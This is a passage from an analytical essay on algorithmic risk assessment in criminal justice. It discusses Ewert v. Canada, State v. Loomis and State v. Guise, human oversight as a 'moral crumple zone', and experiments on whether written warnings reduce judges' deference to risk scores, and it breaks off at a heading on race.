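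Human reasoning is arguably even less open than software, since nobody can recalculate a judge's hunch and judges may not know what moved them. Software could also decide first and a human could hear appeals, which is roughly what UK law now permits for many decisions. These objections limit what the argument can prove. It justifies reasons and a hearing before someone who can change the result, but the hearing need not always come before the decision. The timing should depend on the harm a wrong decision could do before an appeal is heard. An office can reissue a permit that it wrongly refused, but no court can give back a month in jail, and a person deported into danger may never reach the appeal.

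### *Ewert v. Canada* and the duty to check a tool

In the Supreme Court of Canada case *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the prisoner Jeffrey Ewert challenged the validity of five tools that the federal prison service, the Correctional Service of Canada, used to assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The tools' developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. The trial judge found that results from some of the tools had been a factor in decisions about Ewert's security level, parole recommendation and requests for escorted absences. In a later book chapter, *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, Ewert calls what he sees as the error the "fallacy of division", a term from logic for assuming that whatever is true of a group is true of each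 member.

Ewert first complained in April 2000. The prison service conceded that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners. It said it would get an outside opinion but never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint, saying that a review was under way. Two courts then dismissed his case, partly because of that review. When a trial judge ruled in 2015, he had seen no evidence that anyone had completed the review.

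The Supreme Court of Canada held, by seven votes to two, that the prison service had broken a statute requiring it to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The government argued that the statute required only accurate record-keeping, and the two dissenting judges broadly agreed. The majority held that a test result is information about a prisoner. The government had defended the tests as objective, which the majority saw as all the more reason to require the prison service to check them.

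The appeal court had required Ewert to show that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results for Indigenous people. He could not, because his own expert thought some cultural bias was likely but could not say whether it was slight or profound. The Supreme Court of Canada decided it was enough that the prison service had reason to doubt the tools and had not taken reasonable steps to check them. The service had known of the concerns since 2000, and had already researched other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. To keep using the five tools, it would at least have to find out whether, and how far, they worked differently for Indigenous people. Depending on the results, it might then have to change how it used them, or stop.

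Ewert's victory was limited. His constitutional claims failed, in part because he had not proved that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, and the ruling did not overturn any decision about him. Nelligan Law's *Discrimination in Canada's Prisons* quotes the Canadian Association of Elizabeth Fry Societies, an intervener in the case, as complaining that the court left the research to an agency with a long record of not doing it. Hill and Wolfe, in *Ewert v. Canada*, note that the prison system is so opaque that outsiders glimpse such decisions only through cases like this one.

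#### A duty to check compared with a warning

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin faced a similar gap in the evidence. Nobody had finished validating COMPAS for Wisconsin, and some studies had raised the question of whether the tool rated too many minority offenders as high risk. The court acknowledged that any jurisdiction using such tools must be able to monitor them. But its remedy was a written advisement in the report, telling the sentencing judge about these problems.

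The Canadian duty falls on the organisation that holds the records and can commission a study, while the Wisconsin warning leaves the problem to a judge who does not hold the records and cannot commission a study. A judge who learns that scores may be too high for some groups does not know how much to lower them, and in *Ewert* even an expert in such tools could not say. However, an agency can add a warning to every report within days, while Ewert waited 18 years for a ruling, and the research still had to be done after it.

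Research can give officials clearer guidance. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, a response to the ruling, reports enough evidence to justify using Static-99R for Indigenous people, but not the related Static-2002R. The Government of British Columbia evaluated its own tool, the CRNA, and found that it predicted reoffending well for Indigenous and non-Indigenous people. Both governments were assessing tools used in their own justice systems, so independent checks would be welcome. The federal prison ombudsman was still asking for better communication of progress on assessment research in its 2023–24 annual report, according to the Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025).

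### Someone must answer for the decision

- Premise 1: When the state takes away a person's liberty or refuses them protection, someone must answer for it.
- Premise 2: Software cannot answer for anything, and nobody can discipline it or vote it out.
- Premise 3: The official who makes the decision has enough control over it to answer for it fairly.
- Conclusion: A human official must make the decision.

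*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives reason to doubt the third premise. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the reactor core melted, and newspapers blamed human error. Yet the control room lacked a direct indicator for a crucial water level, and managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage in the pipes. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the focus on them drew attention away from the designers,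 managers and regulators.

An immigration clerk who has 90 seconds per case and a manager who counts disagreements with the AI is much more like the operators at Three Mile Island than a judge is. A judge is independent, hears both sides and can reject a score without asking anyone.

#### Green's case against oversight rules

Green takes the objection further, arguing that governments approve doubtful tools on the understanding that a human will check the output. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people cannot do this reliably. The promise of a check therefore makes a flawed tool politically acceptable without making it safer, and if something goes wrong, the agency can blame the person who was supposed to check it.

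Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system falsely matched him. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, which by the chief's own account was wrong 96% of the time. Agencies can also promote a tool's accuracy while playing down its role in decisions. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, then defended it against critics as only a "second opinion".

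Green also finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling. The Wisconsin court hoped that risk scores would improve sentencing, yet it upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Scores can improve sentences only if they change some of them. This is a fair criticism of how the court decided the case, but a weaker objection to the general rule that a score may not be the determinative factor. A score could still change the sentence when other reasons point both ways, although it is debatable whether it would then be "determinative".

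#### Approval before use

Green wants the agency to justify the tool and its oversight before anyone uses it. In the first of two stages, the agency must explain in writing why the tool is appropriate. Some uses would be banned no matter how accurate the tool was. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is, which depends on validation, openness and the cost of mistakes. If the decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on software. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, humans should decide alone. They should also decide alone in mixed cases, unless studies show that the tool improves their decisions. Bail would probably be a mixed case at best.

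The agency would also have to show that the proposed oversight works, first in experiments with ordinary people and then with the professionals who will use the tool. After launch, it would monitor how staff respond, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report and could refuse approval. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

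This plan puts responsibility on the people who choose the tool. It is also more demanding than the duty in *Ewert*, which concerned the accuracy of the tools and arose only after years of use. But it would be expensive, so a small county might buy no tool or copy another county's report.

#### The case for keeping individual oversight

Green does not propose to abolish human oversight. The best argument for keeping it is that some mistakes affect only one case, and approving a tool in advance means judging how it performs across many. For example, a clerk may have attached another man's convictions to the defendant's file. A judge might discover this by asking the defendant about his record, but a council vote or validation study will not reveal it. The defendant also needs someone with the power to release him the same day.

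This argument stands despite evidence that people are unreliable overseers. A check that catches only some wrongful detentions can still be worth having if it causes no more errors than it corrects and nobody uses it to excuse a bad tool. Individual oversight can therefore exist alongside institutional approval, with each party responsible for what it controls. The agency would answer for choosing and validating the tool and for its staff's working conditions, while the judge or caseworker would answer for listening to the person and for the reasons they give.

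### Which premises are empirical

No experiment can establish whether the state owes people individual judgment, a chance to object or an official who answers for the result. These are moral and legal claims. Four other assumptions are open to testing:

- People who know a relevant fact outside the formula use it to improve on the tool's recommendation.
- People who see a risk score still give proper weight to purposes other than risk.
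- People who review a tool's output remain able to disagree with it when they have good reason to.
- People who read a warning about a tool adjust the weight they give to its output in the right direction.

If the first is false, the argument from missing facts fails, but a defendant still needs someone to hear his challenge. If the second is false, a judge may decide every case in person and still neglect desert or rehabilitation. If the third is false, the official who signs the decision is close to being a moral crumple zone. If the fourth is false, the approach in *Ewert* looks better than the one in *Loomis*, because it does not rely on the reader to correct the score.

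## The written warning required in State v. Loomis, and whether it works

In *State v. Loomis*, decided in July 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ordered that every presentence report with a COMPAS score carry a written warning about the tool's limits and prohibited uses. The court expected the warning to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but cited no test of whether such warnings do. Researchers have since tested the warning on members of the public, with discouraging results.

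### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences after a drive-by shooting in which they believed he was the driver. Loomis denied taking part and said he drove the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the rest, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them when choosing a sentence. The two convictions carried a maximum of seventeen and a half years in prison.

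The judge ordered a presentence report, which included a COMPAS assessment. Its bar chart rated Loomis from one to ten on three risks: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. He scored high on all three. In the report, the corrections department already warned judges not to use risk scores to choose between prison and probation or to decide how harsh a sentence should be.

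The prosecutor still argued that the high scores were factors in choosing the sentence. The judge had been warned not to use the score to decide on prison, but told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his record, his history on supervision and the risk assessment. One case proves little, and the judge may have treated the score as evidence about whether officers could supervise Loomis safely, but the case gives some reason to doubt a remedy that consists of more warnings.

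Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that a judge does not know whether it compares a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge answered that the score had only corroborated the other findings and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it.

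On appeal, Loomis argued that the score's secret formula, its basis in group data and its use of gender each violated due process. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three claims. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing if they observe certain limits and cautions. It also upheld the sentence because it accepted that the trial judge had given the score little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer had conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

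The court should have been more skeptical of the idea that the score corroborated the judge's findings. According to the developer's guide, COMPAS risk scores rest largely on criminal history, which the judge had already counted against Loomis. A score based mainly on a person's record will usually match the conclusions of a judge who has just read that record, so the match adds little evidence.

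### Limits on use

The advisement contains two kinds of text. The limits restrict what a judge may do with the score, while the cautions are information about the tool. There are three limits:

- A judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison.
- A judge may not use the score to determine how severe the sentence is, which includes its length.
- A judge may not treat the score as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community.

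The court also required a judge who considers a score to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Within these limits, a judge may use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether supervision would be safe, and to set its conditions, such as drug tests or electronic monitoring.

A judge who breaks one of the limits makes a legal error that a higher court can correct, but ignoring a caution has no such consequence. The judge who sentenced Loomis had never seen the new cautions, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin still upheld the sentence.

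Even the limits are hard to enforce. Suppose a judge is inclined to grant probation, sees a score of 9 and changes her mind. In her reasons she lists the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record, which are real and could support prison. She has met the duty to give independent reasons, even though the score determined the result. A higher court could discover this only if she admitted it. In *Loomis* the main evidence that the score had made no difference was the trial judge's statement after Loomis had challenged the sentence.

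One member of the court wrote separately to insist that judges may "consider" a COMPAS score but may not "rely" on it. The distinction is clear when a judge reads the score and sets it aside (consideration) or sentences by the score alone (reliance). Most of the difficult cases fall in between, when the score decides a question that the other facts left open.

### The five cautions

The court also ordered that the advisement inform judges of five cautions. The table paraphrases them.

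| Caution | What a judge can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's claim to trade secrecy has prevented disclosure of how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores | Nobody in court can check the calculation | Whether the score repeats facts the judge has already weighed |
| Scores rest on group data and can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual | "High risk" is not a finding about this defendant | How many people in the group reoffended |
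| Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as higher risk | A minority defendant's score may be too high | How much too high, and at which scores |
| COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has finished a validation for Wisconsin, and tools need constant monitoring and re-norming | "High" means high compared with people who may differ from Wisconsin's offenders | The local reoffending rate for each score |
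| The developer intended COMPAS for corrections decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | Evidence that it works for those decisions may not carry over | Whether it is good enough for any use at sentencing |

Re-norming a tool means recalculating its comparisons with a current sample of the people officials use it on. If the comparison group is out of date, a person may get a high score only because offenders in general have changed. The court also expected agencies to revise the list of cautions. If someone validated COMPAS in Wisconsin, for example, the advisement should drop the caution about the missing study or explain the results.

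The court left useful information out of the warning. Its opinion discussed an analysis of some 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated at higher risk, while white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated low. Northpointe, the developer, disputed the analysis. The warning mentions only that some studies have "raised questions" about minority offenders, so a judge who reads it has no reason to suspect that a white defendant's low score might be too low.

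The court also knew of a 2010 study for California's prison service that found COMPAS reliable overall, but found that only the general reoffending scale, not the violence scale, met the conventional standard of accuracy. That finding would have given judges a reason to trust the violence score less than the general reoffending score, but the five cautions do not distinguish between the scores.

### Abrahamson's duty to reason on the record

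In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson joined the majority but would have gone further by asking any judge who considers a risk score to explain in open court how relevant the tool is to the sentence and what its strengths and weaknesses are. She hoped this would keep judges informed about the research and give higher courts something to review.

Under this rule, the judge in *Loomis* might have had to say that the general score was high, that it probably reflected a record already counted against him, that nobody had validated the tool in Wisconsin, and that the score therefore added nothing. Loomis could have appealed on any of these points the judge got wrong. An advisement gives a defendant much less to appeal on, because it shows that a warning was in the file but not whether the judge read it or what difference it made.

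The proposal is weak because judges can't explain how a tool works if nobody has told them. Abrahamson reported that her court repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it without giving a reason. She called the refusal a mistake, since the court could have read the brief while keeping in mind the company's interest in selling its product. A busy trial judge is unlikely to do better than the state's highest court, and may end up copying the same paragraph about the tool's strengths and weaknesses into every case.

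Still, even a badly written record of reasons lets lawyers see which part of the score a judge relied on and answer it in the next case. Research on the tool can also be easy to explain. One study Abrahamson cited found that four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted later arrests as well as COMPAS did. A judge who knew this would have good reason to ask what the score added to the file.

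### *State v. Guise* in Iowa

Iowa's courts faced a similar dispute over a presentence report that contained almost no information about the risk tool used. Montez Guise kicked down his ex-girlfriend's door in breach of a no-contact order and pleaded guilty to burglary. The prosecution recommended probation. The report mentioned the tool in only one sentence, which stated that someone had completed an "Iowa Risk Revised" and that it indicated intensive supervision. The judge rejected the plea agreement and sent Guise to prison for up to ten years. The judge gave heavy weight to his record and a new offence while on release, but also cited the tool's recommendation as a reason for prison, even though it was about how closely to supervise him in the community.

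Iowa's intermediate appeal court ordered a new sentencing without the tool. The record did not show what the tool measured, how staff scored it or whether anyone had validated it. Wiggins (2018), writing for the state's highest court in *State of Iowa v. Montez Javon Lamont Guise*, set that ruling aside on procedural grounds and restored the sentence. Guise had told the trial judge that she could rely on the report, and he raised due process only on appeal, so the court never decided whether the constitution requires cautions like Wisconsin's.

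Justice Appel agreed with Wiggins on the result but wrote at length about what a fair process would need. A defendant normally sees the presentence report only a few days before sentencing, which is enough time to ask the judge to note a tool's limits but too little to challenge its reliability. To make that challenge, a poor defendant needs a judge's permission to hire an expert, the state will want its own expert, and the hearing may be delayed for weeks. A defendant who is already in jail and expects probation would have to stay there longer to make the challenge. Appel also asked whether the tool counted arrests and dismissed charges. Iowa judges may not hold these against a defendant directly, so a score that included them would bring them in through "the back door".

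The Wisconsin advisement looks better when compared with Guise's report. Guise's lawyer did not object to the tool, and Appel could not tell whether this was strategy or ignorance. Five printed cautions would at least have shown the lawyer what to ask. A warning can therefore help the defence even if it has no direct effect on the judge, as long as the lawyer reads it in time and has the means to follow it up.

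Iowa has since accepted risk tools without settling the constitutional question. In the Iowa Supreme Court's *State v. Headley* (2019), another defendant lost his due process claim because he had not raised it at sentencing. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2020) quotes the *Headley* ruling that the tools "provide pertinent information that a sentencing judge may consider". Greer (2021), writing for the same appeal court, also held that judges may consider them and again found a due process complaint barred because the defendant had not objected. Legislators went further in a 2019 amendment to the law on robbery sentences, which lists a "validated risk assessment" among the factors that a judge considers when setting the mandatory minimum (*State of Iowa v. Demetrias Martin*). An Iowa judge may therefore use a risk score to help decide how much of a robbery sentence someone must serve, while the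 second limit in *Loomis* forbids a Wisconsin judge to use a score to determine how severe a sentence is.

### How far to discount a score

A comment on *Loomis* in the *Harvard Law Review* criticised the advisement because a judge cannot act on a warning without knowing how far to discount the score. Suppose a Black defendant has a COMPAS score of 8, and the judge reads that the tool may rate too many minority offenders as high risk. That warning is equally consistent with treating the 8 as a 7, treating it as a 4 or ignoring it. If she reads that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin, she does not even know whether to move the score up or down.

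Judges are less equipped to discount a risk score than the testimony of a witness with a grudge against the defendant. A defender of the court could reply that judges handle vague warnings all the time, and weigh such testimony against the other evidence without being told how much of it to believe. But a judge has met many people with grudges, and the defence can question the witness about this one. She has no comparable experience of a risk tool's errors, because she seldom learns what became of the people she sentenced, and even more rarely how their scores compared with the results. The defence also cannot question a secret formula.

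The obvious repair is to give judges the local reoffending rate for each score, though it does not follow that they will decide differently.

### Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment

In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested Wisconsin's solution, the written warning. They recruited 878 members of the US public with jury experience. The participants judged fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. In the main version, participants decided whether to grant bail before seeing the machine's prediction. They also estimated how likely the defendant was to reoffend and reported how confident they felt.

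According to the summary in Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the court's warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Participants also did not become better at identifying people who went on to reoffend.

A warning can change what people believe without changing what they do. Suppose a participant refuses bail whenever she thinks the chance of reoffending is above 50%. She puts one defendant's chance at 75%, and a warning about the tool lowers her estimate to 65%, but she still refuses bail. The warning would have changed her decision only if her first estimate had been close to 50%.

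The experiment tested the warning on bail decisions, but Wisconsin requires it for sentencing. Bail in the experiment was a yes-or-no decision, so a small change in belief could easily have left the decision the same. A sentencing judge also chooses among many possible conditions of supervision, and a modest change in her estimate of risk could mean monthly rather than weekly reporting. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the warning would affect decisions with many possible outcomes.

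The researchers also tried several changes to the warning and the task:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The warning in easily accessible language | Essentially the same |
| The accessible warning, plus information about the low accuracy of machine predictions | Essentially the same |
| The court's warnings, with no unaided decision first | Still no effect on bail decisions |
| More cases of violent crime, with a prediction of either general or violent reoffending | No change in the results |
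| Feedback on results and a reward for correct answers | A small effect, short of the usual statistical threshold |
| Feedback, rewards and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth |

The first change rules out the explanation that the court's legal language was too difficult. The second partly tests the Harvard criticism, because these participants received information about the tool's accuracy. But a person who learns that a tool is often wrong still does not know how far to discount the score in front of her, or whether that score is wrong. The experiment is evidence against adding a general statement about accuracy, but it does not show whether a reoffending rate for each score would work better.

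The warnings still had no effect on bail when the researchers removed the first decision. This addresses another objection, that people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, which could hide a warning's effect.

The last result is the most worrying. With feedback, rewards and strong graphics, the warning finally made participants follow the advice less, as a court presumably wants, but they rejected good advice more than bad. A general warning gives people reason to doubt every score without showing them which scores are unreliable. Those who become suspicious may reject the predictions that conflict with their own impression of the case, and many of those predictions will be right if the tool predicts better than they do.

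If each of the 878 participants took part in only one version, each version had perhaps a hundred people, and a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Even so, different versions repeatedly showed no effect, so the Wisconsin wording is unlikely to have a large effect on lay decisions about bail.

### A test of the caution about race

A smaller experiment tested one caution from the list on 225 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Three equal groups read the same forty profiles of people arrested in Broward County and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. One group saw only the profiles, which included race, age, charge and criminal history. The second also saw the COMPAS scores. The third saw the profiles, the scores and a sentence, copied closely from the *Loomis* advisement, about whether COMPAS disproportionately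 rates minority offenders as higher risk.

| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and score | 51.0% |
| Profile, score and warning | 53.5% |

COMPAS by itself was right 65% of the time. People who saw the warning did slightly better than those who saw the score without it, but the difference was one extra correct answer in forty cases and could easily be chance. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the warning.

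The result is weaker evidence against the warning than it looks. The score had not significantly changed participants' accuracy, so there was no clear harm for the warning to undo. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure, because a person could give the score half as much weight and still get the same number of cases right, particularly when everyone does only slightly better than chance. The caution concerns minority offenders, so the natural measure is whether people who read it lowered their estimates for Black defendants with high scores, which the overall percentages do not show.

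The researchers then ran a second experiment with the same forty defendants, in which they altered the scores. One group saw scores three points below the real ones and another saw scores three points above, within the limits of the scale. Participants' own risk ratings, based on the same profiles, averaged 3.88 in the group with low scores and 5.96 in the group with high scores. The scores therefore influenced people, even though accuracy had not changed significantly in the first experiment. The second experiment did not compare the effect of altered scores with and without the warning. That comparison would be a much better test of the *Loomis* advisement, because it would show directly whether people who read the warning moved less towards a wrong score.

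### What lay participants can show about judges

Neither experiment included judges. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) points out that lay participants in such studies make predictions, whereas experts make decisions, but argues that the results can still show general patterns in how people work with a tool. Engel and Grgić-Hlača came closer to court conditions by asking for bail decisions and recruiting people with jury experience, but jurors do not set bail, and the participants' decisions did not send anyone to jail.

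*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), an earlier experiment on bail, used payments to try to imitate the pressure on real judges, who know that they affect people's lives and may also worry about re-election or promotion. Paying participants for correct predictions, or for avoiding one type of error, did not make them more sensitive to the machine's advice, but paying them to follow the advice did. Although money is a poor substitute for responsibility over someone's liberty, the result suggests that what a court rewards may matter more than how much is at stake. A judge who fears the headlines after releasing someone with a high score has an incentive to follow the score, whatever the advisement says about its limits.

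Some differences between judges and lay people could make the warning work better on judges. Judges are used to setting aside information that the law forbids them to use, or at least to trying. Unlike participants in an experiment, they also hear from a defence lawyer who can read out the warning and explain why it matters in the case, and they must give reasons that a higher court may examine.

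Other differences between experiments and sentencing suggest the warning may work less well on judges. Participants see it for the first time and have been asked to pay attention, while a Wisconsin judge sees the same text in one presentence report after another, and people tend to stop reading text that never changes. Judges also have firm views about which defendants are dangerous, formed over years in which they rarely learned whether they were right. A judge could ignore the warning when the score matches her view and remember it when the score does not.

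We therefore cannot safely assume that judges will do better or worse than the public. Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, surveys the experiments on whether judges are subject to the same psychological effects as other people, which lay samples alone cannot show. The lay experiments can still shift the burden of proof to the advisement's supporters, because the case for it rested on a plausible guess about how readers would respond, and ordinary readers in the available tests did not respond that way. A state about to introduce an advisement could test its effect on judges directly by attaching the text to a random half of its presentence reports for a year and comparing the sentences.

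## Deference: what it is and what experiments show

A person defers to a tool when seeing its output moves their decision closer to that output. A judge who would have reached the recommended result anyway has not deferred. A judge who would have released a defendant without conditions, but orders weekly reporting because the tool recommended a curfew, has partly deferred even though she did not follow the recommendation. Deference can be sensible, as when a judge replaces her own poor guess with the tool's better prediction.

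### Five patterns in one bail case

Psychologists distinguish several ways people respond to advice. To illustrate them, suppose the 21-year-old arrested for stealing a car, who has a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, is in a county whose matrix recommends detention for anyone with that score.

**Automation bias** means following a tool's output when other available information shows that it is wrong, or failing to look for such information. A tool might score a defendant 5 when his score should be 3, because its data still include a pending charge that prosecutors dropped last week. A judge who reads about the dropped charge and still detains him because of the 5 shows automation bias. So does a judge who never opens the file because the tool has already given a score. If the charge is still pending and nothing in the file contradicts the score, a judge who follows it has deferred to the tool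 without automation bias.

**Anchoring** is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number seen earlier. A judge who sees a score of "5 out of 6", which sounds like 83%, might adjust downwards and settle on a 60% chance of a new arrest, when she would have said 40% without the number. Her estimates are invented, but the actual rate for this score in New Mexico was 34%. Anchoring can mislead a judge even when the tool's score is correct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list it among the biases that experiments have found in both jurors and professional judges.

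**Selective adherence** means following a tool's output mainly when it matches what the person already believes about a group. A judge who thinks young men from the defendant's neighbourhood are dangerous accepts his risk score of 5. When a man from a wealthier area has the same score and a similar record, she dismisses the score as a quirk of the formula and releases him. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, so the pattern appears only when someone compares many cases.

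**Algorithm aversion** means giving a tool's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Suppose the judge released a man with a low score last month, and he robbed a shop. She now distrusts every score, so when the clerk corrects the defendant's score to 3 and the recommendation changes to release, she detains him on a hunch.

**Algorithm appreciation** means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. For example, a judge might be unmoved when a probation officer tells her that a defendant has a one-in-three chance of a new arrest, but detain him when software gives the same figure. Her response may be reasonable if the software has a better record than the officer.

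Each pattern needs a different test. Researchers have to know how accurate the tool is to show aversion. Showing appreciation requires a comparison with a human adviser, and showing selective adherence requires at least two groups of defendants. An experiment can find no sign of one pattern without ruling out the others.

### Why agreement does not measure deference

Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges in one county agree with the recommendation in 80% of cases when they see it. The judges read the same criminal records that the tool scores, so the 80% includes cases in which they would have agreed without seeing the recommendation. If they would have agreed in 74% of cases without it, seeing it produces a net increase in agreement of only 6 percentage points.

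Even the net shift can understate the tool's influence. If agreement with the tool rises from 74% to 80%, the recommendation might have turned six disagreements in every hundred cases into agreements and changed nothing else. It might also have won over the judges in 16 cases and put them off in 10, perhaps because they resented being told what to do. The tool changed six decisions per hundred in the first scenario and 26 in the second.

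In the first part of a bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 103 members of the US public, most of whom had served on a jury, read 50 cases from Broward County, Florida. They predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Then they saw a computer program's prediction and could change their answer.

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the program before seeing its prediction | 3,692 of 5,150 | 71.7% |
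| Agreement afterwards | 3,982 of 5,150 | 77.3% |
| Net shift towards the program | 290 of 5,150 | 5.6 points |
| Answers changed in either direction | 390 of 5,150 | 7.6% |
| Initial disagreements that became agreements | 340 of 1,458 | 23.3% |

A reader could cite the 77.3% to call the program powerful or the 5.6 points to call it harmless. The last row is the most relevant to a defendant whose score is wrong, because he needs a judge who disagrees with the tool to keep to her own view. Participants who disagreed with the tool gave way in almost a quarter of cases.

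Courts seldom know what a judge would have decided without the risk score, and the judge's stated reasons may not reveal it. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges at pretrial hearings selectively invoked risk scores to justify punitive measures. A judge who has already decided to detain someone can cite a high score and leave out a low one. The transcript then makes the high score look decisive, even though it did not determine the decision.

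A score can also affect a judge without changing the decision. In the bail experiment, participants whose first answer matched the program's were afterwards about one point more confident on a seven-point scale than those whose answer it contradicted. Clear cases may explain part of that gap, because they produce both agreement and confidence. Still, the finding is a reason for caution when a judge says, as Loomis's judge did, that a score merely corroborated the judge's own view.

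### How far people move

Yes-or-no answers reveal only the shifts that cross a line. Researchers who ask for a number can measure how far each person moves towards the advice:

*weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

If a judge first puts the risk of a new arrest at 30%, then sees the tool's estimate of 50% and settles on 42%, she has moved 12 of the 20 points between her estimate and the tool's. The weight she gave the tool's estimate is therefore 12/20, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its estimate.

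Giving advice little weight does not prove good judgment. Logg, Minson and Moore explain in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that a person who gets advice from one randomly chosen adviser should generally average their own estimate with the adviser's, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically move only 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice, and their accuracy suffers. If a tool predicts much better than the judge does, the right weight is above 0.5.

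This method requires a first estimate, and asking for one may change how people respond to the advice, because they have already committed themselves. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, avoided the problem by comparing two groups. One group saw only a defendant's profile, while the other saw the profile and the tool's estimate together. For each defendant they calculated:

*influence = (average with the score − average without it) ÷ (score − average without it)*

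The formula follows the same logic but uses estimates from the group without the score in place of the missing first estimate. It measures the average response, so it cannot identify which individuals deferred. It is also unreliable when the tool and the unaided group nearly agree, because it divides by the difference between them, and dividing by a very small number gives extreme results. Green and Chen therefore left out 112 of their 500 defendants.

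### Small and large effects

In Green and Chen's experiment, 554 people recruited online estimated how likely each of 25 defendants was to be arrested or miss a court date before trial. They answered on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten and earned more for accurate estimates. The average influence of the score was 0.61, so people gave it more weight than their own judgment. This seems to conflict with the bail experiment in which only 7.6% of answers changed.

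| | Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | Green and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 | 554 |
| Form of the answer | Yes or no | Percentage |
| When people saw the advice | After answering | With the profile |
| Comparison | Same person before and after | Groups with and without the score |
| Size of the effect | 7.6% of answers changed | Average influence of 0.61 |

The form of the answer could explain much of the difference between the two experiments. The judge who moves from 30% to 42% gives the tool a weight of 0.6, but if she predicts rearrest only when the chance is above 50%, her answer is "no" both times. The same people could therefore show a large effect when they give probabilities and a small one when they answer yes or no.

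When people see the score probably matters too. Of the 156 participants who described to Green and Chen how they had used the score, about half had started from it and adjusted, and 37% had formed their own view first. People who start from the score tend to anchor on it, while those who form a view first have a position to defend. Other researchers tested the order directly by giving people wrong advice, supposedly from an AI system, in simulated criminal cases. The advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgment. The experiments that required people to answer before seeing the score may therefore understate its effect on a judge who reads it at the top of the file.

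Payment is a less likely explanation, although Green and Chen paid for accuracy and the first part of the bail experiment did not. In a later part of the bail experiment, paying for correct predictions did not make people more responsive to advice, but with only 20 people in each group, a small effect could have gone undetected.

#### Lenient and harsh advice

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that advice was more effective when it predicted that a defendant would not reoffend. Participants switched to "will not reoffend" 260 times and to "will reoffend" 130 times. But they had many more opportunities to switch in the lenient direction, because their initial predictions were more pessimistic than the program's. They disagreed with the program by predicting reoffending in 1,149 answers and by predicting no reoffending in 309.

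Proportionally, however, seeing harsh predictions reduced those disagreements more (by 26% overall) than seeing lenient ones did (18%). The published counts therefore show that a tool more lenient than its users will mostly move them towards leniency, not that people find lenient advice more persuasive. Whether a tool will put more people in jail depends partly on how strict a county's judges already are.

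### Unequal responses by race

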